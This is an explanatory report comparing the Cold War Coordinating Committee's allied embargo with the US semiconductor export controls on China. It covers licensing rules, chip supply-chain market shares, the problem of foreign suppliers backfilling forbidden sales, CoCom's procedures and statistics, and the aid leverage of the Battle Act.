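# Allied coordination of semiconductor export controls: the Cold War Coordinating Committee and the American chip controls on China

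## Why does the United States need other countries to control chip exports?

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or know-how abroad without a government licence. Since October 2022 the United States has used such controls to keep advanced computer chips, and the machines that make them, away from China. From 1950 to 1994 it and its allies similarly withheld strategic goods from the Soviet Union and other communist states through an informal body in Paris, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). In both periods American law could stop American firms from selling, but what the rival could buy also depended on firms in other countries.

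Most of the goods in question are dual-use items, meaning products or technologies with both civilian and military uses. Whether an export control needs foreign help depends on its aim. Casey (2023), in *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report written for the US Congress, distinguishes controls that aim to keep a product from a foreign buyer from those that aim only to keep Americans from supplying it, or to signal disapproval. The United States restricts the export of horses for slaughter, for instance, and that rule can serve its moral purpose even if every other country keeps shipping horses. The chip controls aim to keep the product from the buyer, so they work only if the buyer cannot get it elsewhere.

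### How licensing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Department of Commerce, writes and administers the American rules for dual-use exports. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. An American firm that wants to export an etching machine, for example, finds the machine's classification number on the Commerce Control List and checks it against the buyer's country on a chart. An X in the box generally means that the firm must apply for a licence. Goods under the Commerce Department's authority that are not on the list fall into a residual class, EAR99. Most commercial products in that class need no licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *US Export Licenses*, but the destination, recipient or intended use can still create a requirement.

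So a control can attach to the item, to its end use or to its end user. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from a Washington research institute, gives examples from the chip rules. In October 2022 BIS added four entries to the control list for high-performance chips and the related equipment and software. It also created an end-use control: exporters now needed a licence for otherwise uncontrolled items if a Chinese factory would use them to make advanced chips, which at the time meant processors of the 16-nanometre generation or newer, and memory above a similar threshold. (CSIS counts services as a further kind of control, because Americans also need a licence to help such a factory even when no American product is involved.)

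The best-known end-user control is the Entity List, on which BIS names foreign organisations that it considers a threat to American security or foreign policy. Anyone sending them an item under BIS's authority needs a licence, and BIS usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides which organisations to list. Under the regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

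Officials can add a firm to the Entity List without showing that it has broken a rule. In November 2026 BIS listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company, and six other firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) reported that BIS cited a significant risk that the firms were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users, but did not claim that any diversion had taken place.

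### Why AI chips became a military matter

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect in November, sets out the official case for the controls. Large numbers of advanced chips give a company the computing power to train and run powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Those models could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional arms, coordinate cyber-espionage and cyberattacks, and spread disinformation.

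This is a forecast of what the models could do in an adversary's hands, and the chips are ordinary commercial products. BIS acknowledges their commercial use in the same rule, which exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies from its new limits on data centres. Licensing officers can't tell the two uses apart from the chip itself, so they look closely at the customer and the purpose.

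The United States also wants to preserve its lead over China. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, said the United States was a couple of years ahead and added, "No way are we going to let them catch up." An ally can accept the argument about weapons without caring much about preserving an American lead.

### How a chip is made, and where

A chip starts as a design. A company such as Nvidia, which owns no chip factories, draws the circuits with specialised design software and licenses some ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms. It then sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to order. The foundry works on a thin disc of silicon, the wafer, in a repeating cycle:

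1. A deposition machine lays a very thin film of material on the wafer.
2. A coating machine spreads photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, over the film.
3. A lithography machine projects the circuit pattern onto the resist through a mask. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light; the generation before uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light.
4. An etching machine cuts away the film wherever the resist no longer protects it.
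5. Cleaning tools strip off the leftover resist, polishing machines flatten the surface, and measuring instruments check the result.

At some stages another machine shoots atoms into the silicon to change its conductivity and form transistors. Copper wiring goes on top. The foundry tests the wafer, and a packaging firm (or the foundry itself) cuts the wafer into chips and encloses them. An AI processor's package also holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States.

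American companies are strongest in designing and selling chips. LaRocca (2026) reports in *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* that companies headquartered in the United States made 53.4% of world chip sales in 2025. But only about 10% of the value added in wafer fabrication was produced in the United States in 2022, according to figures reproduced in *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a book on the Taiwanese chip industry. The largest foundry, TSMC, keeps more than 90% of its capacity in Taiwan. A processor designed in California can therefore go from a Taiwanese factory to its buyer without entering the United States.

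The United States is strong in chip design software, though estimates of its market share vary. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* puts the share at 96%, using data from around 2021. *Taiwan at the Core* gives about 70% to the three leading firms, which are all based in the United States, though one is German-owned. The most detailed recent figures for chipmaking machines come from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and those for foundries come from Counterpoint Research (2026), a market analysis firm.

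| Step | Leading suppliers | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | United States 69%, Taiwan 17%, China 12% | 2024 | *Taiwan at the Core* |
| Foundry work | TSMC (Taiwan) 75%, Samsung (South Korea) 6%, SMIC (China) 5% | third quarter of 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| Lithography machines | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 2024 | CSET |
| Resist coating machines | Japan 96% | about 2021 | Lin |
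| Wet etching and cleaning machines | Japan 72%, United States 16% | about 2021 | Lin |
| Deposition machines | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11%, China 7% | 2024 | CSET |
| Dry etching machines | United States 59%, Japan 29%, China 11% | 2024 | CSET |

American firms also specialize in measurement equipment, led by KLA of California. Across all chipmaking equipment, American firms earned 43.7% of the ten largest suppliers' revenue in the third quarter of 2025, Dutch firms 27.7%, Japanese firms 24.1% and the one Chinese firm 4.4%. The International Trade Administration's *2016 Top Markets Report* already put the combined share of the United States, the Netherlands and Japan at over 90% of a market then worth $37 billion. By 2025 the market had grown to $136.2 billion, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*.

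A chip factory needs every machine in the production cycle. Even with the best etching tools, it cannot make a leading-edge chip without an equally advanced lithography machine. Officials therefore speak of chokepoints, which are steps where a few suppliers could hold up the whole process. The United States controls some of these, but the tightest is EUV lithography, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those machines.

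### Backfilling: an example with numbers

Suppose a Chinese chipmaker buys 100 etching machines a year at $5 million each, 60 from an American firm and 40 from a Japanese one. If Washington forbids the American sales and the Japanese firm has the capacity, the Japanese firm sells all 100. The chipmaker still gets its 100 machines, and $300 million a year in sales moves from the American firm to the Japanese one. This is called backfilling, when a foreign supplier makes a sale that an export control has forbidden to its competitor.

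The damage can build up, because equipment makers pay for the next generation of machines with sales of the current one. American chip companies spent 19.3% of their sales on research and development in 2023. At that rate, the American firm in the example would have about $58 million less for research and development every year, while its rival would have more.

Now let the machine be harder to replace. Call *r* the share of the forbidden sales that other suppliers can make good. The American firm loses $300 million whatever *r* is, but the chipmaker's loss changes a great deal:

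| Share replaced (*r*) | Machines the chipmaker still gets | Machines denied | American revenue lost per machine denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 0 | nothing denied |
| 90% | 94 | 6 | $50 million |
| 50% | 70 | 30 | $10 million |
| 0% | 40 | 60 | $5 million |

The last column is the price of a machine divided by (1 − *r*), so it rises steeply as substitutes become available. Acting alone makes sense near the bottom of the table, especially when the American firm was the only supplier, because the chipmaker then gets no machines.

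The example makes unilateral controls look slightly worse than they are. Casey points out that removing one seller may still raise the buyer's costs even if others remain. If the Japanese firm used its new position to charge 10% more, the chipmaker would pay an extra $50 million for its 100 machines. Lost revenue also overstates the loss to the United States if the American firm can sell the same machines to another buyer. Measurements of the real cost are scarce. In 2000, a Congressional Research Service survey of earlier studies found estimates for all American export controls ranging from 0.007% to 0.2% of national output, which is too wide a range to be very informative.

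For EUV lithography machines, *r* is zero, but the seller is Dutch. The Dutch have a smaller version of the American problem with the best DUV machines, because Nikon of Japan also makes them and had about 9% of the market around 2021. In physical and chemical vapour deposition, two ways of laying down films, American firms held 86% and 78% of the market in 2024. Washington therefore has a good chance of hurting a Chinese factory on its own in these markets, although Chinese firms had already reached about 10% and 7%. The American position in polishing machines looks less secure. American firms held 60% of that market in 2024, and the Chinese share had jumped from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it through Hwatsing.

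Market shares are only a rough guide to *r*, since a small supplier may or may not be able to expand quickly. CSET also calls them a lagging indicator, but the direction is clear enough. TechInsights likewise found that Chinese equipment makers had gained from openings that foreign suppliers left under the American-led restrictions. An agreement with allies can stop a Japanese firm, but not a Chinese one, from taking the American firm's place. By cutting off the alternatives, it also gives Chinese factories more reason to help the Chinese supplier improve.

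The United States needs foreign governments' help even with products that no other country can make, because a buyer in a third country can pass them on. The November 2026 rule that restricts data centres also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. The stated reason for the requirement is that the risk of diversion in those five countries is higher than normal.

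American officials have acknowledged the limits of acting alone. After the October 2022 rules came out, one told Reuters that the controls would become less effective over time unless other countries joined. Raimondo said in December 2024 that she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026) extends the point from machines to memory chips, for which the United States depends on South Korea.

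### Two ways to close the gap

Washington can persuade the other supplier's government to adopt a matching control. In the example, Tokyo would then forbid the Japanese sales, and the chipmaker would get no machines from either firm. Tokyo might hesitate because its firm would lose the $500 million a year it would otherwise earn from this customer. The real sums are far larger. China bought $49.3 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, more than a third of the world total, according to SEAJ (2026), the Japanese equipment makers' association.

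Agreements to coordinate export controls have ranged from standing bodies with a closed membership, such as CoCom, to understandings among two or three governments on a single set of products. Casey notes that none has created a legally binding international commitment. Each government applies the common policy under its own law and can stop doing so.

The other way is extraterritorial control, in which a state applies its own rules to foreign firms' transactions outside its territory. The United States tells the Japanese firm directly that it needs an American licence. It does this mainly through the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which covers some foreign-made goods because they were made with American technology, software or equipment. If the firm obeys, the chipmaker cannot get the machines, just as under an agreement, even if Japan's government has not consented.

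But that leverage depends on how easily the Japanese firm can replace American inputs, which is the same problem one step earlier in the supply chain. A House committee raised this concern in 1983, reporting that American controls had led foreign buyers and manufacturers to avoid depending on American products and technology.

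## How did the Coordinating Committee decide what could be sold?

CoCom's member governments agreed on common lists of goods they would not sell to communist countries. They also met every week in Paris to decide whether to allow particular sales of those goods. One member's objection was enough to stop a sale or a change to the lists. But the committee had no legal powers, so every decision depended on the members' own export licensing.

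### A committee without a treaty

In 1948 the United States began restricting exports to the Soviet bloc and asked the European countries that received its aid to adopt similar controls. It first negotiated with each government separately. By mid-1949 officials recognised that they needed a joint arrangement, according to a declassified CIA account. In October representatives of the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium met informally in Paris and formed a Consultative Group, in which ministers or their deputies would settle broad policy. In January 1950 the group agreed to create a permanent Coordinating Committee for the daily work. The committee first met in February, although *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, gives 1 January as the start of operations. The Consultative Group later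 lapsed, and the committee took over its role.

CoCom's seven founding members were the six countries at the October meeting and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined in early 1950, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. No other country joined for more than thirty years. Lewis (1990), in *COCOM*, dates Spain's entry to late 1985 and Australia's to April 1989, which brought the membership to seventeen. By then every NATO country except Iceland belonged. Sweden and Switzerland stayed out because they were neutral, although both made some of the listed goods. They cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably, and tried to avoid sales that would cause a serious quarrel with the members.

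The members never signed a treaty, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) doubted that they had ever put their understanding in writing. In the early 1980s the CIA's *COCOM Book Cable* called it a "gentleman's agreement" with no standing in international law.

Several governments wanted CoCom kept out of public view. Some of the Europeans whom Washington approached in 1949 doubted that the embargo was legal, and publicity could cause trouble at home. According to a record held by the Truman Library, when American officials raised the need to publish details of the controls, the French ambassador asked whether general terms would do. One of the Americans replied that the operation was in fact no longer secret, but the ambassador was certain that people in France did not know about it. In London, a minister told Parliament in 1954 that the committee's proposals had "never been made public",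 though governments announced their own decisions, according to Hansard (1954). Italians were especially reluctant to admit that their country belonged, even though CoCom's chairman was Italian. The Italian Communist Party had won almost a third of the vote shortly before OTA made its study.

West German officials told the US Office of Technology Assessment that CoCom would probably collapse if it became a formal organisation. They expected the French to refuse to acknowledge it publicly. A treaty would also have to go through national parliaments, where governments would have to defend the embargo in open debate. French officials liked CoCom as a "gentlemen's club" and wanted it looser still, with general guidelines instead of arguments over individual sales. One said France wanted to make its own judgment about how to protect itself from the Russians. Informality let both governments take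 part in the embargo without justifying it to voters, but it also left the United States with no legal remedy when a partner acted independently.

### Three lists

CoCom kept three lists. The munitions list covered military goods, and the atomic energy list covered reactors, their components and sources of fissionable material. Members rarely argued about either. Most of the work concerned the industrial list of dual-use items, such as computers, jet engines and air traffic control equipment. OTA described three grades of control within it:

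| Grade | What a member could do |
|---|---|
| International List I | Sell the item only if CoCom approved an exception |
| International List II | Sell up to an agreed value or number of units; larger sales needed an exception |
| International List III | Sell the item, but monitor how the buyer used it and report the sale to CoCom |

Most of the disputed goods were on List I, which ran through ten groups, from metalworking machinery to rubber products.

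CoCom worked from its members' proposals and had no method of its own for deciding what belonged on the lists. In 1978 the members agreed on some criteria for strategic goods, which the National Academies' *The U.S. and Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (1991) sets out. Goods designed for and used in military systems went on the munitions list. The other two lists were for unique technology that would significantly help an adversary's forces, and for goods in which the communist countries were so deficient that they could not close the gap within a reasonable time in a war. These criteria still left plenty of room for argument. For example, a government that wanted to sell computers to the Soviet Union could claim that the Soviets already had adequate ones, and governments opposed to the sale could dispute this.

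The lists were secret, but the secrecy was thin. Some members published their national lists, which were nearly identical. Anyone could also take the American list, remove the items marked as purely American controls, and get close to CoCom's industrial list. Two researchers, Cupitt and McIntyre, used published lists and private interviews to estimate how many items CoCom had embargoed over the years. OTA reproduced their figures, including these:

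| Date | Items |
|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 |
| January 1952 | 285 |
| March 1954 | 265 |
| August 1954 | 170 |
| July 1958 | 118 |
| August 1965 | 161 |
| September 1972 | 151 |
| March 1976 | 149 |

The CoCom list more than tripled by the middle of the Korean War and shrank quickly after the fighting stopped. From the mid-1960s it hardly changed. Item counts are a crude measure of strictness, however, because one entry can cover a whole industry. *Export Controls* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, describes one entry that accounted for about half of all export control cases. Its definition embargoed virtually everything in its field, and a series of notes released some of it. GAO counted 105 industrial categories on the CoCom list at the time, and the United States controlled another 38 on its own.

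### Changing the lists

The members reviewed the lists every few years. For the 1978–79 review, each government had to submit its proposals to add, delete or redefine items at least four months before the talks began. Other governments could then make counterproposals, preferably 45 to 60 days before the talks, but only on items already raised. After the first of two rounds of talks, delegates received a draft of the changes everyone had agreed on. They could still revise an item in the draft if two countries backed the revision. The new list would take effect 60 days after the members accepted it.

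Governments had to send their proposals by 2 June 1978 and their counterproposals by 18 August. Negotiations opened on 2 October, with ten months set aside for them. The members therefore needed more than a year to update a list that covered fast-changing fields such as computing.

An item stayed on the list if no government raised it, as happened with 23 of the 105 categories in 1978. American specialists recommended dropping one item because it had limited uses and some communist countries could already make it, but officials did not finish the proposal in time. No other government mentioned the item, so GAO expected it to remain under control. The specialists worked in eleven technical groups, which were supposed to report by 1 March 1978. Most of the final reports came about two months late, and none of the groups chaired by the Defense Department met the deadline. Group members did the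 reviews on top of their normal jobs, with no separate budget.

Unanimity made it even harder to remove items from the control list. A CoCom decision passed if no member objected, even if some disliked it. The United States could therefore block any loosening of controls, and any other member could block a tightening. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* (1987), the work of an expert panel, supported unanimity for adding items but not for removing them. This would have ended the American veto over removals. Under the existing rule, one objection could keep the other governments formally committed to a control they no longer believed in, and they might then enforce it carelessly.

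Members could also agree that an item was sensitive and still disagree about how to control it. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, a 1959 dispute between the United States and the other members over three pieces of electronic equipment delayed the whole new list from 1 January to 1 February 1960. The other members wanted to sell the equipment and notify CoCom afterwards. The Americans thought this would leave little meaningful control and proposed consultation before each sale. The others opposed this because they expected Washington to object to most requests.

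### From Paris to a national licence

Firms got export licences from their own governments, not from CoCom. The committee's decisions were in effect recommendations, as a State Department official told Congress in 1976, and each member government carried them out under its own export control law. Japan, for instance, copied CoCom's embargo list into its own list of goods that needed a licence. A French exporter dealt with French officials, and only a French court could punish it for breaking French rules.

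Governments could agree on a list and still apply it differently. The 1987 panel found that in doubtful cases American firms tended to ask for permission or turn down the order, while foreign firms were more likely to ship the goods. American businessmen often complained about a French sale of semiconductor technology to Poland that American controls would have stopped. The committee also had to rely mostly on what its members told it. The CIA thought this was perhaps the committee's greatest limitation, because exporters had to report their plans honestly and governments then had to bring the cases to Paris.

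A government could go ahead with a sale after CoCom had refused it by declaring a "national interest exception", but this happened only about a dozen times in thirty years. Governments far more often kept awkward cases out of the committee. For example, when Britain first proposed to sell Harrier jump jets to China, it dealt directly with other governments at the highest political level.

#### Import certificates and delivery checks

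Listed goods could also reach the Soviet bloc through another Western country. From 1952 members guarded against this with two documents, the import certificate and the delivery verification. If a Danish firm wanted to buy a listed machine from West Germany, the Danish authorities gave it an import certificate that named the goods and the German seller. The firm sent the certificate to the seller, who presented it when applying for an export licence. Once the machine arrived, Danish customs officers issued a delivery verification, which the German authorities could match against the certificate.

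The two documents were hard to match because they described the same goods differently, as a German delegate complained in CoCom's *A Meeting of the Sub-Committee on Export Controls 18th-20th November 1958* (1959), a secret report at the time. Import certificates used the wording of CoCom's lists, while customs officers used the wording of the customs tariff. The delegate also explained how a dishonest importer could misuse a certificate. The importer obtained it for one purchase, then bought the same quantity of goods in the same country and used the certificate to get them out, intending to send them somewhere else. No delivery verification would arrive, but the goods would be gone before anyone noticed. The chairman asked members to recover unused certificates, through diplomatic channels if necessary.

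Goods passing through a third country on their way to the Soviet bloc also needed a transit certificate showing that the exporting country had approved the shipment. Members thought the system worked well where it was in force, but the French pointed to gaps in Austria and the Swiss free zones. Not every member joined these schemes promptly. Turkey accepted most CoCom obligations in 1954 but was still studying import certificates, as the American representative Hughes (1954) reported from Paris. Three decades later, CoCom members as a group asked for import and delivery documents from only a handful of non-member countries. The 1987 panel called surveillance of exports to third countries the weakest link in the system.

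### One exception request

In 1977, for example, a French firm that wanted to sell an embargoed computer to a Polish hospital would apply to the French authorities, describing the machine, the buyer and the intended use. It might include a signed promise from the buyer to use the computer only for that purpose. An American official admitted that such letters might have limited effect but said that "it makes us feel good" to receive them. If the French government supported the sale, its delegation in Paris would submit an exception request to CoCom, and the other members would send the details to their capitals.

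In Washington the request went to the State Department's Office of East-West Trade, and then to specialists at Commerce, Defense and Energy. They looked at the computer's technical capabilities, the hospital, and whether Poland could buy a similar machine outside CoCom. An interagency working group that also included the Treasury considered the case, with the CIA advising. If its members disagreed, the case could go up to the deputy assistant secretaries and then to the assistant secretaries. The State Department could not give an American answer in Paris, where decisions had to be unanimous, until the other departments agreed.

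CoCom was supposed to decide 18 days after France submitted the request. If a member was not ready, the deadline automatically moved back two weeks, and France could then grant further extensions a week at a time. If no member objected, the committee informed the French government, which could then issue the licence. Members could also attach conditions, such as restricting how the hospital used the computer or asking the firm to supply a less capable model.

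The Americans routinely missed the deadline. In the first half of 1977 they decided only 41 of 202 requests by the first discussion date and another 31 within the two-week extension. GAO found that some American export control officials did not know the deadlines existed. Most other delegates could decide requests themselves, but the American delegate had to wait for Washington. In a trial, the delegation recommended answers to 27 requests, and Washington later reached the same answer on 25 of them.

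GAO also examined 76 requests that CoCom had resolved in the second half of 1977. Of these, 48 did not need a separate American licence for re-export, and CoCom took an average of 57 days to resolve them. But GAO had deliberately included every refusal and withdrawal, so this average overstates how long the process usually took. The approved requests submitted in 1977 took about 29 days, past the first deadline but within the two-week extension. Other governments also caused some of the delay. In five cases that the Americans held for more than 90 days, American officials said the original request lacked essential information, and the submitting governments took between 85 and 266 days to supply it.

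These delays encouraged suspicion. French officials told OTA that governments blocked sales of a new product until their own firms could make it too. Smaller countries lacked technical experts and sometimes asked industry advisers to review a request, which might give a firm useful information about a competitor's sale. The 1987 panel looked for evidence that the United States had used the process for unfair commercial advantage and found none. By the late 1970s, some CoCom members blamed Washington's cumbersome procedures for the delays.

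#### How often CoCom said no

The members approved most of the requests that they considered. OTA reproduced the following counts, which also came from Cupitt and McIntyre:

| Year | Requests | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending | American requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 | 567 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 | 798 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 | 457 |
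| 1977 | 1,087 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 | 419 |

The United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that CoCom refused in 1977. It also made the most requests, and received about half of all approvals between 1971 and 1978. The count of refusals includes no American requests in any of the four years. The American government had already examined those requests before sending them to CoCom, and hardly anyone else objected to sales. Other governments found this hypocritical, though there was a less cynical explanation for the large American share. American firms were the preferred or only suppliers of many computers, and computers made up at least half of the exceptions total in every year from 1973 to 1977.

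CoCom refused only 1 to 3% of requests, but the share it approved by value could be much lower than that rate suggests. In 1976 it considered requests worth $446 million, approved $162 million (36%) and refused only $24 million. Governments withdrew another $187 million in requests, almost all of it from outside the United States, so a few very large sales must have failed without a formal refusal. In 1977 the approved share rose back to 68%. Neither the refusal rate nor these values include sales that firms never proposed because they expected a refusal, or that national officials stopped before they reached Paris.

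Approved exceptions were worth $11 million in 1967 and $214 million in 1977, before adjusting for inflation. The lists also had "administrative exception notes" that let a government license less capable versions of certain goods itself and simply notify CoCom, according to a summary of the 1985 American export law in the Reagan Library. Sales under these notes came to roughly $100 million a year around 1979. GAO found the reporting of these sales very poor. Only the major members had filed reports since 1972, the reports were on average 18 months overdue, and there was no evidence that American officials used them.

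### A stricter list for China, and then an easier one

During the Korean War, the members set up a separate China Committee and embargoed more goods for China than for the Soviet Union, a gap known as the "China differential". ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* describes the China controls as a punitive response to China's intervention in Korea, whereas CoCom aimed at a long competition with another superpower. The China list was correspondingly broad. According to a copy released by the CIA, it covered machine tools in general but exempted those designed for making civilian hardware, such as needles, pins, buttons and nails.

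After the war, Britain, Japan, France and West Germany all pressed for fewer restrictions. Japan sent Washington a list of 111 items it wanted freed from control, and Britain indicated it might drop the extra controls on its own, according to the CIA's *Summary Report and Recommendations*. Meanwhile, governments increasingly used exceptions. For the more sensitive goods, they had to consult the committee first and show that they were getting something adequate in return. For goods on the special China list and a few other items, they only had to report the sale afterwards. A British minister told Parliament in July 1956 that Britain and other members were keeping the China Committee informed of the exceptions they made (Hansard, 1956).

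The easier procedure soon allowed large sales of embargoed goods to China. The CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957) reports that exceptions for China reached $79 million in 1956. China's recorded imports from the committee's members rose from $110 million to $202 million in a year.

In May 1957 France proposed to end the differential within six months to a year, while the United States offered to free many items if its partners tightened controls on the rest. Neither plan won unanimous support, and a meeting in Paris on 17 May broke up without agreement, a minister told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1957). A small group of delegates then proposed a compromise, which the United States and a majority of the members accepted, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal did not. The British government thought it "farcical" that firms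 could sell goods to Russia but not to China, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Trade with China*. The Soviet Union could pass such goods on to its ally.

Unanimity had given Washington a veto over the common list, but Britain could change its own law alone. On 3 June 1957, the British government stopped waiting and announced that it would amend its export order that week (Hansard, 1957). Until then, it would license anything for China that did not need a licence for the Soviet bloc. The other members felt they had no alternative and went along, although the United States was still giving them substantial aid. The China Committee stopped operating as a separate body.

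The United States kept its own total embargo on China. The CIA thought China could buy virtually every American product elsewhere, and that ending the allies' stricter list for China would save China about $35 million a year in prices and transport. China had already been getting many of the embargoed goods through intermediaries, at a premium. By these estimates, the stricter list had made some imports more expensive without keeping many of them out.

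In the 1980s, by contrast, CoCom treated China more leniently than the Soviet Union. West German officials had warned in 1979 that doing so might cause CoCom to disintegrate, and French officials thought it would make a mockery of CoCom's security purpose. CoCom nevertheless accepted an American proposal for easier treatment of China in 1985, and it did not disintegrate. Members set higher technical thresholds for China, known as the "China Green Line", and reviewed only exports above them. They also agreed to handle requests for exceptions for China faster. American companies had formerly sought most of their exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union, but now sought most of them for sales to China.

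### Computers, chipmaking equipment and the core list

Controls on sales to the Soviet Union tightened in the 1980s. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, the United States persuaded its partners to stop granting exceptions for Soviet purchases of items under the general embargo. In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years and began a full review of the lists. By 1985 members had added certain machine tools, robots, software, telecommunications switches and certain types of semiconductor manufacturing equipment.

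Controls on chipmaking machines have a different rationale from controls on chips, because a country that buys the right production equipment can go on making components for itself. In the late 1970s, American reviewers were already looking for "keystone equipment", meaning machines on which a whole production process depends. They also wanted to control design and manufacturing know-how directly. Other governments replied that their legal powers covered equipment but not know-how, and that nobody could really separate a technology from the product. CoCom endorsed further work on intangible know-how in 1985.

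Computers were harder to control because ordinary models kept improving. A threshold that covered only powerful machines one year could cover common office equipment a few years later. The members argued for ten years over which computers to deny to the Soviet military. In the mid-1980s they agreed to take the less capable models off the list, and the 1987 panel considered this perhaps the most important result of the review.

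Canada, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan kept pressing for a shorter list, arguing that they could enforce fewer controls better. The Americans replied that the Warsaw Pact could adapt many of the listed goods for military use. Within the US government, the Defense Department was usually the most reluctant to relax controls. Its influence declined after communist governments fell across Eastern Europe in 1989, and the United States took a much more flexible position at a meeting in Paris in June 1990. The members agreed there to replace the industrial list with a new, shorter "core list", due in the spring of 1991. They also agreed to give Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland special treatment in limited areas, and eventually to give broader special treatment to countries that posed less of a threat and could stop Western technology from leaking to others.

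## What made allies go along during the Cold War?

American aid, and the threat of losing it, only partly explain why the allies cooperated. In CoCom's early years the United States gave Western Europe far more in aid than the region's whole trade with Eastern Europe was worth, and Congress threatened to end aid to any country that broke the embargo. But no president ever carried out the threat, and in 1954 the allies won a large cut in the embargo lists while American aid still exceeded their eastern trade. CoCom then lasted another forty years. American technology, military protection and the allies' own fear of the Soviet Union explain much of the rest of their cooperation.

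### What the aid was worth

The Swedish economist Gunnar Adler-Karlsson set American aid beside East-West trade in a 1968 history of the embargo. OTA reproduced his figures in *Multilateral Export Control Policy*. Rounded to billions of dollars, they are:

| Year | Economic aid to Western Europe | Military aid | Total aid | Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 6.3 | none | 6.3 | 1.8 |
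| 1950 | 3.8 | under 0.1 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 1951 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 1952 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 1953 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 1.7 |
| 1954 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 1955 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The last column adds imports to exports. In 1949 aid was more than three times this trade, and trade did not exceed aid until 1955.

These totals understate the pressure on a government in one respect. The embargo covered only listed goods, so a country that obeyed it lost only part of its eastern trade but risked all of its aid if it broke it. But most of the aid from 1953 onwards was military, which a government short of dollars could not use to buy coal or grain. Economic aid alone had fallen below the value of eastern trade by 1952. Stopping military aid would also have weakened the forces that the United States was counting on to help defend Europe.

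### The Battle Act

In October 1951 Congress passed the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act (*Public Law 213*), usually called the Battle Act. Congress had put conditions on aid before, and the new law replaced two earlier provisions. An official called the Administrator decided which goods other countries had to embargo. If a country that received American aid knowingly let any of those goods go to the Soviet bloc, the United States was to end all military, economic and financial assistance to that country.

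The law allowed no exception for weapons or atomic energy materials. For petroleum, strategic transport goods and the most important items used in making arms, the president could continue the aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security. He had to consider what the country contributed to the common defence, how much the aid mattered to the United States, how badly the country needed imports from the bloc, and how good its export controls were. He then had to give his reasons to six congressional committees. For less sensitive goods, aid would end if the president found that a country was not cooperating effectively or did not give him enough information to judge whether it was.

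The embargo lists took effect on 24 January 1952, and President Truman soon used his power to make exceptions. He continued aid to the Netherlands after it let oil-drilling equipment go to Poland, to Italy after a grinding machine went to Romania, and to Denmark after a tanker went to the Soviet Union. In December he did the same for Britain, France and Italy, which had allowed shipments of ball bearings, rolling-mill equipment, forging machines and other goods worth $2.5 million. All these shipments fulfilled commitments the governments had made before the lists took effect. In many cases the eastern buyers had already delivered timber, grain or coal in exchange.

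Truman explained the December decision to continue aid in a letter to the committees, published by the Truman Library (1952). Britain and France accounted for about four-fifths of defence spending by NATO's European members, and he thought that neither they nor Italy could keep up their military effort without American help. Ending the aid would put at risk "a $25 billion investment in Western defense" over shipments worth one ten-thousandth as much.

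He also expected that cutting off aid would send more strategic goods east. Italy still bought an eighth of its imported coal from the Soviet bloc in 1951, and Britain relied on the bloc for timber and animal feed. American aid had helped these countries reduce such purchases and resist Soviet demands for strategic goods in return. So aid supported the embargo partly by helping allies bear its economic cost, whether or not they feared losing the money.

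CoCom's exception procedure gave presidents another way to avoid cutting off an ally's aid. If the United States agreed in Paris to an ally's sale, the president could cite the committee's approval as grounds for continuing aid to that ally. OTA therefore attributed the unbroken record of aid to American policy decisions and did not take it as proof that every ally had obeyed the law.

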